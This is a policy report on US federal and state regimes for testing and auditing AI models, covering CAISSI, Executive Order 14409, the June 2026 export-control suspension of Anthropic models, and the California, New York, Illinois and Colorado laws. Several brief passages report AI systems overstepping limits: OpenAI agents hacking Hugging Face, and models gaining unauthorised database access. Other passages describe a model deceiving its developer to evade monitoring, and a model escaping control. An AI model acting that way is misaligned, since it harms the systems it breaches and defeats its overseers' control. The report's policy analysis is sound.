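No general federal statute requires companies to test or audit AI systems. Some older laws still apply to particular products. Software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. But a company can release a chatbot or a hiring tool without showing any federal agency a test result. The government runs three testing programmes for AI models, all officially voluntary:

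| Programme | What it measures | Who runs it | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | CAISSI, a centre at NIST | The developer and government evaluators |
| AI Technology Evaluation | Performance on datasets kept secret from developers | Another division of NIST | Everyone, through a public leaderboard |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | Security agencies, led by the National Security Agency | The government, and developers "as appropriate" |

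In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to cut off public access to Anthropic's two most advanced models for more than two weeks. Critics argue that developers of frontier models now need the government's permission to release them.

### One testing centre, three names

CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration announced in June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). By late October 2026 it had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it still tests ordinary commercial models. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has replaced the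 term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements. NIST did not publish a breakdown, so it is unclear how many models the centre tested early enough to affect a launch.

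The centre gets better access than most outside evaluators. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified facilities. But its agreements with developers are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", and a developer can decline to sign one.

The centre's remit is narrow. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and does not mention discrimination. The centre also checks foreign models for backdoors and compares their abilities with those of American models. It has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so it did not need an agreement with either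 developer.

CAISI is also the AI industry's main contact in the government, and part of its job is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Because it depends on companies' cooperation and defends their interests overseas, it has some reason to avoid embarrassing them. This strengthens the case for publishing its test results, though it does not show that the tests are lenient.

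### NIST's public leaderboard

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, is the most open of the three programmes. Data providers submit an original dataset and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit a model (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the models in a closed environment, so developers cannot train on the test data.

A hospital with 5,000 unpublished patient notes, for example, could submit them to NIST to find out which leading model summarises them most accurately. Developers could compare their models with rivals on the same data and metric. NIST will publish each model's score with a measure of its uncertainty, which many developers leave out.

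The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests, but has set no dates and will expand as capacity and interest allow. In the early phases, it will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add, which may favour tasks with simple scoring over the open-ended work that is hardest to evaluate. Developers that expect poor results can choose not to take part. The leaderboard ranks models but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough for a hospital to use.

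### What the June 2026 order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

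The first was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The EU and several US states instead define the largest models by the computing power used to train them. Testing what a model can do is better in principle, since a model trained with less computing power might still be good at hacking. But outsiders can't check a classified score, while they can estimate computing power. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model whose only danger was that it could help with biological weapons would not reach the threshold.

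The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers, with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

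The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before the public release. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The benchmark determines which models qualify for review, but the order does not specify what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

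A separate clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The clause offers limited protection, because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the clause does not mention export controls, and that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them.

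Early critics disagreed about whether the order should have gone further. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Another article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt.

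### How the government shaped two releases

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could keep a model off the market without a licensing scheme. According to *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that wants the government to release its rules, the department's export-control bureau issued a directive to Anthropic on 12 June about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The complaint says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access to both models worldwide. It adds that officials had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

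The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans also lost access, perhaps because the company could not check every user's nationality in ninety minutes.

The government first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It has not published their names or explained how it chose them, according to Protect Democracy. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

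On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

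Both delays were short, at 18 days for the controls on Anthropic's models and about 12 days for GPT-5.6. But without published criteria, another developer can't work out what it would have to show to avoid the same treatment.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials briefed invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details.

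Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed sources who were briefed on such meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" (Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). If the term means "close to the best available", the threshold will rise as models improve, so a model that required review in August might not require it a year later, even though it would be no less dangerous.

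The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A voluntary American scheme could do little about Chinese open models anyway, but excluding American ones is harder to justify. A company can switch off a closed model after discovering a problem but can't recall an open one, so early testing is more valuable for open models.

The final version also had no process for companies to report incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so companies had to rely largely on memory. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme.

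On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the framework, the terms, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmark or thresholds. It sued the agencies on 1 September. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the White House's cyber office refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

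The good reasons for keeping a hacking benchmark secret do not apply to the rules of participation. Officials have acknowledged that the framework is unclassified, but one told reporters that this did not oblige them to "broadcast" it to everyone.

The secrecy also makes it harder for other testers to do their work. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research separately reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 AI agents had taken part. Both accounts were public within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that the people working on this kind of failure do not know whether the government's review tests for it.

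### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. It says the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat, which means other companies' later cooperation is not fully voluntary.

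Critics who usually want less regulation reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating a preapproval regime that is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Biden's 2023 order used an older defence law to make developers report information to the Commerce Department, but did not require approval before release.

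The administration says companies can choose whether to take part. The order calls for working with industry and avoiding "overly burdensome regulation", and explicitly states that it does not require licensing. There is also a reasonable case for acting quickly when a model may help people break into hospitals or banks. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

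"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of June and early July, because one company lost access to its market and the next waited for clearance. It is less certain that the practice has continued. Protect Democracy alleges that the government applies its review to each new release, but outsiders have no records to confirm this, and two cases in one month could also have been an improvised response to unusually capable models. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the pattern a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which may be more accurate than describing it as a settled licensing system.

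A related criticism is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that collects electronic intelligence, would both set a secret standard and apply it. The order has three departments develop the benchmark together, but the director sets the final threshold after consulting others. Wilson Sonsini reads the order as also letting the director decide whether a particular model qualifies. Developers would see assessments only "as appropriate", with no deadline for an answer and little ability to challenge it.

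The NSA has expertise in hacking that a civilian agency would struggle to match. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want early use of a model for reasons unrelated to safety. A second body with security clearance could hear appeals and check the NSA's decisions without publishing the benchmark. China's regulator also keeps its test questions secret, but companies there can read the standard they have to meet.

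Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out favouritism. Since February 2026 the Pentagon has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it wants to designate a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress treats the dispute as a reason for distrust, though it offers no evidence that the dispute led to the June directive. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether officials had treated Anthropic and its competitors alike.

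### What remains for discrimination

Neither CAISI's stated priorities nor the classified benchmark covers discrimination. The risk of being sued over disparate impact, even when it is unintended, has given companies a separate reason to test for discrimination.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and directed the Attorney General to begin repealing some of them. The EEOC moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil-rights regulations for organisations that receive its funding. The EEOC's plan to rescind its hiring guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, would continue the same policy.

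Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. If an employer's screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, the EEOC is now unlikely to pursue the employer, but a rejected applicant can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantages them.

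Private lawsuits give employers less incentive to test than an active regulator does. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone what the selection rates were, whereas the EEOC can demand an employer's records. If the agency also stops requiring employers to keep those records, applicants will find it harder to prove a case.

The administration wants agencies to stop relying on evidence such as impact ratios. Paired tests come closer to showing unequal treatment, which remains illegal and which the administration says it opposes, although a plaintiff alleging it normally has to prove intent. Paired tests may therefore keep more of their legal value than impact ratios, even if agencies no longer use the four-fifths rule.

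The clearest remaining federal duty to test applies to the government's own AI. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their likely effects, including on civil rights, and monitor them afterwards. High-impact systems include those whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or access to services. Agencies had a year to comply, but their senior AI officials can grant waivers. The memorandum sets no common measure of bias, and each agency assesses itself. According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to help evaluate AI before purchase by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies.

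The federal government has also opposed Colorado's attempt to fill the gap. The Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against the state's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed writing federal oversight of frontier models into law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than inside the national security apparatus (Nolan, 2026). The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address frontier risks.

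A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would combine a federal framework with a temporary block on certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. If Congress blocked state audit requirements and kept federal testing voluntary, developers could face fewer mandatory tests than they do now.

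## What do US states require of AI developers and their auditors?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety plan and follow it. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year. California is setting rules for AI auditors but does not require any company to use one. None of the three states sets a test that a model has to pass. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect.

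### Safety plans that companies write themselves

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, and the two laws now have identical requirements for safety plans and transparency reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

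Both laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company with $100 million in revenue that trained such a model would have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but not a safety plan.

The laws call this plan a frontier AI framework. In it, a company explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to serious incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). When the company releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

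"Catastrophic risk" covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes a hiring tool that rejects every woman and a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice.

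Both states leave it to each company to decide how much risk is too much, but a company breaks the law if it does not follow its own plan. For example, if a company promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, and then skips the test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised outside tests only "where appropriate."

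The case for this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later.

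SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

Both states had considered requiring audits. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, required a yearly third-party audit, which SB 53 left out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an earlier text of the RAISE Act also required one, with a published report. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the final version has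 no audit requirement.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two laws with the one that Illinois passed next:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
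| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people.

### The first year of SB 53

Ziosi and her co-authors published their report in November 2026, about a year after SB 53 passed. They write that previously hypothetical dangers were documented during that year. For example, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 also inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

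According to the report, SB 53 is a critical first step, but California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials also have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed the safety plans should be, and which incident reports to deal with first. These are good reasons to improve the law, but they do not show whether companies followed their plans or whether any model became safer.

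Some of the authors now work for organisations with a stake in the outcome. One has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

The concern about incident reports seems justified. Before SB 53 passed, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the wording that Illinois later enacted, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that, under this definition, OpenAI would not have had to report its models' attack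 on Hugging Face.

### What the Illinois auditor has to do

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, with bipartisan votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large.

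The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which is a familiar source of pressure on financial auditors. The Act does not expressly stop an audit firm from selling the developer other services.

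Few firms are likely to qualify at first. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but none yet exist for evaluating frontier models.

Auditors will be entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. That is much better access than most outside evaluators had at the end of 2025, but the developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act mentions "materials" but not access to the models, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests might have to argue for that access.

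The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section, and any material deviations, with an explanation
- recommendations for complying better
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest
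- the method and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

Illinois requires auditors' reports to disclose more than most evaluation reports have, but they do not have to state the auditor's fee, how long the auditor spent on the audit, or when the conclusions expire.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe and justify the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy, but the Act gives them no express right to see the unredacted version. The first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

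A critical report leads to a fine only if the attorney general sues. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking the safety plan. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and far less for the largest developers. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million. Damage to a company's reputation from a published finding may therefore matter more than the state fine.

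### Checking compliance or testing safety

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan, not whether its model is safe. Suppose a developer's plan requires extra safeguards for any model that completes 60% of the tasks in a test of hacking ability. Its new model completes 55%, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test, reported the score correctly and followed its plan.

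Developer B set its threshold at 30%. Its model completes 40%, and the company adds the extra safeguards two weeks later than its plan requires. The auditor would probably have to report a deviation, even though B's model is weaker and has better protection. A reader who compared only the auditors' conclusions would trust the wrong company. The next year, B might raise its threshold or describe it more vaguely.

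An auditor judging safety would have to ask whether 60% was a sensible threshold, whether the testers had drawn out the model's full ability, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. No agreed method exists for answering any of these questions. Illinois auditors can recommend improvements, but only to help the developer comply.

A compliance audit can still find problems that a test of the model would miss. The auditor may find that a company skipped a test it had promised, left a bad result out of its published summary, or let managers overrule the safety staff without recording why. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is an improvement over SB 53. Auditors can also use existing methods for much of the work, such as checking records and interviewing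 staff.

Some people want states or Congress to go further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on auditors, quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei called for qualified outsiders to test the largest models for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

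Anthropic also proposed that evaluators publish their own review of a developer's risk report and say whether they disagree with its assessment of the level of risk. This would give readers an outside opinion on safety, which the Illinois law does not require. But if another evaluator disagreed, a regulator who blocked a release because of one review would need to explain why that review was right.

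### California and Virginia prepare for auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, changed so much before it passed that summaries of earlier drafts are misleading. The June version would have created a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard, a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. Technology trade associations opposed the bill. The final version, which the Senate approved 37–0, has neither the commission nor the two kinds of standard.

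The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency a smaller task. By 1 January 2028, the agency must set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), meaning auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. It must consider applicants' technical staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also decide what would lead it to suspend or end a designation, such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

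Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Two IVOs could therefore both get the state's designation and test the same chatbot in incompatible ways. The agency could narrow these differences over time, because it has to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

SB 813 makes hiring an IVO and undergoing an audit voluntary, but gives companies a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a patient sues because a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, the company could cite an IVO's audit of the system, and the patient could reply that the audit never covered medical advice. Giving audits this limited weight seems sensible while audit methods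 are immature, since a firmer guarantee would protect companies that had passed a weak audit.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit, meaning one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies its certifications, its operating procedure and any standards it applies. There is no exam, and the register must include a statement that the state does not endorse the auditors on it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the text.

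The law's rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors may not assess systems they helped to build or audits of their own work. A firm cannot assign anyone who worked for the company in the past 12 months in a role connected to the subject of the audit. Staff may not look for a job with the company during the audit, but they can join it the day after the audit ends. An earlier draft of the law would have made them wait 12 months.

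AB 1405 requires each audit report to describe the limits of the work, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. This would fix one of the worst omissions in current evaluation reports, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company it examined, and neither has to publish it. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting many of these rules.

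California will therefore regulate AI auditors before it requires much AI auditing. When the Assembly committee analysed SB 813 in July, the state had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit, and neither new law adds one. The register will be useful if a later law requires audits. It opens a year after Illinois starts requiring them, too late to help developers choose auditors for their first Illinois audits.

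Virginia's HB 797 requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how to license AI auditors and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Unlike California's register, a licence could require auditors to prove their competence.

### Discrimination laws without bias tests

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes.

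Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It relies mainly on notice and appeal, according to 葉安庭's (2026) article *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見* for the Taiwanese news service SunMedia. For example, a Denver bank that uses such a system to assess loan applications must tell applicants about it beforehand. If the bank rejects an application, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it, and to tell the applicant how to ask for a human review. The applicant can also correct any wrong data.

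These rights help a person whose file contains a mistake, but they are a poor way to find discrimination. If the system approves 40% of men and 30% of women with similar finances, each rejected woman may get a plausible explanation based on accurate data. Someone has to compare the groups to see the gap, and the new law's main duties do not include this. If a victim proves discrimination under Colorado's other laws, the developer and the company using the system share liability according to fault.

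The law's reach depends heavily on what "materially influence" means. The phrase covers any output that is more than a trivial factor, including a score or a ranking, so it would probably cover a tool that counted for a third of the decision, which New York City's hiring law would not. The attorney general asked for views on both a low and a high threshold. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, wants a narrower rule than the October 2026 draft (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

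Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was on hold in October because of xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 Act. The draft rules still kept the January start date.

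California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, under the state's consumer privacy law. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), many automated systems may fall outside these rules because the privacy law applies only to certain businesses. A company that operates in both states will have to check each system against two quite different thresholds.

### Fifty sets of rules or one

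Companies often object that separate state laws create a "patchwork" of different requirements for the same product. The Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado's draft rules differ unnecessarily from similar frameworks elsewhere, and that the state has published no estimate of their cost. The Chamber wants any duties to start at least twelve months after the rules are final.

The objection is fairly weak for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. A developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within the shortest one. The yearly audit is the main extra cost, and it applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Illinois has also barred its cities,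 including Chicago, from regulating frontier models.

The complaint is stronger for discrimination rules. An employer with staff in Denver, New York City and Los Angeles faces three laws that define a covered tool differently, and calculating impact ratios for one does not satisfy the notice duties in another. Many affected employers are also much smaller than a frontier developer. A single federal rule would be cheaper to follow, but federal agencies are doing less in this area, so blocking the state laws now could reduce applicants' protection without replacing it.

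President Trump signed an executive order in late 2025 aimed at limiting state AI regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one through preemption, so Congress is the larger threat to state audits.

The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This ban would probably apply to the Illinois audits, but perhaps not to Colorado's law, which concerns how companies use AI in decisions. In return, the leading developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer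 advocates opposed the draft, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models would go beyond anything in the three state frontier laws, but to use it, officials would need a way to decide which models were unsafe.

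The effect of preemption on audits therefore depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law that copied SB 53 would end the country's only mandatory audits of frontier developers, while the House draft would require them nationwide and more often. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own if those rules require equally strict independent audits, but no current federal rule does.

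## How can governments use evaluations to hold companies accountable?

Governments can use tests of AI systems to hold companies accountable in at least six ways: they can make the company publish the results, require an outside audit, withhold approval for a release, run their own tests, refuse to buy from companies that fail, or let injured people sue. Each method needs a different kind of standard, and a company can comply under any of them without making its systems safer. There is little evidence from AI on how to prevent this, and the best evidence comes from a randomised trial with polluting factories in India. In that trial, a package of reforms to how auditors were chosen, paid and checked led auditors to report far more honestly and factories to pollute less.

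### Six ways to act on a test result

| Instrument | How a result leads to a consequence | What a standard has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory publication | Customers, investors and journalists react to the result | What a company must report, in a form that allows comparison |
| Compulsory outside audit | The auditor reports failures, and a regulator or the company's board acts on them | Criteria, access and the auditor's qualifications |
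| Approval before release | The government blocks a model that is too risky | A pass mark and a way to appeal |
| Tests run by the regulator | Officials find a problem and order a fix or a fine | A procedure that officials can repeat and defend in court |
| Purchasing conditions | Public bodies buy only from companies that pass | Minimum results for each use, such as summarising patient notes |
| Liability | A court makes the company compensate its victims | What tests a careful company would have run |

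Requiring companies to publish information is the easiest of these measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US state bills and foreign rules repeatedly require frontier developers to publish a safety plan, often in redacted form. But a developer can comply with a vague plan, or describe its good results at length and its bad ones in a sentence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which came out before the state's frontier law, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) later quoted the report's warning that, as with tobacco, "companies can distort public understanding despite available evidence". A common reporting form would make omissions easier to spot, but someone would still have to check that the entries are true.

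An outside audit provides that check, but a company can limit what the auditor examines. It might offer its public chatbot for audit while its staff use a more capable model internally. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on its own servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and an audit of the public service would miss this weakness. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

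Requiring approval before release has the most direct effect, and it depends most on a pass mark. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the federal government was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria", and a company cannot deliberately meet criteria it has not seen. If the criteria are public, a company can tune its model to the test, or get one version approved and then change it. It could also avoid the approval process by not releasing the model and using it only internally, where the model could still escape or help build a more dangerous successor.

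When a regulator runs the tests, the company no longer chooses the tester. China's internet regulator does this for political content, and the EU's AI Office can do it for the largest models. But the regulator needs enough skilled staff. Brundage and colleagues say that the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart has far less. Companies can also learn what officials tend to ask and train their models on similar questions.

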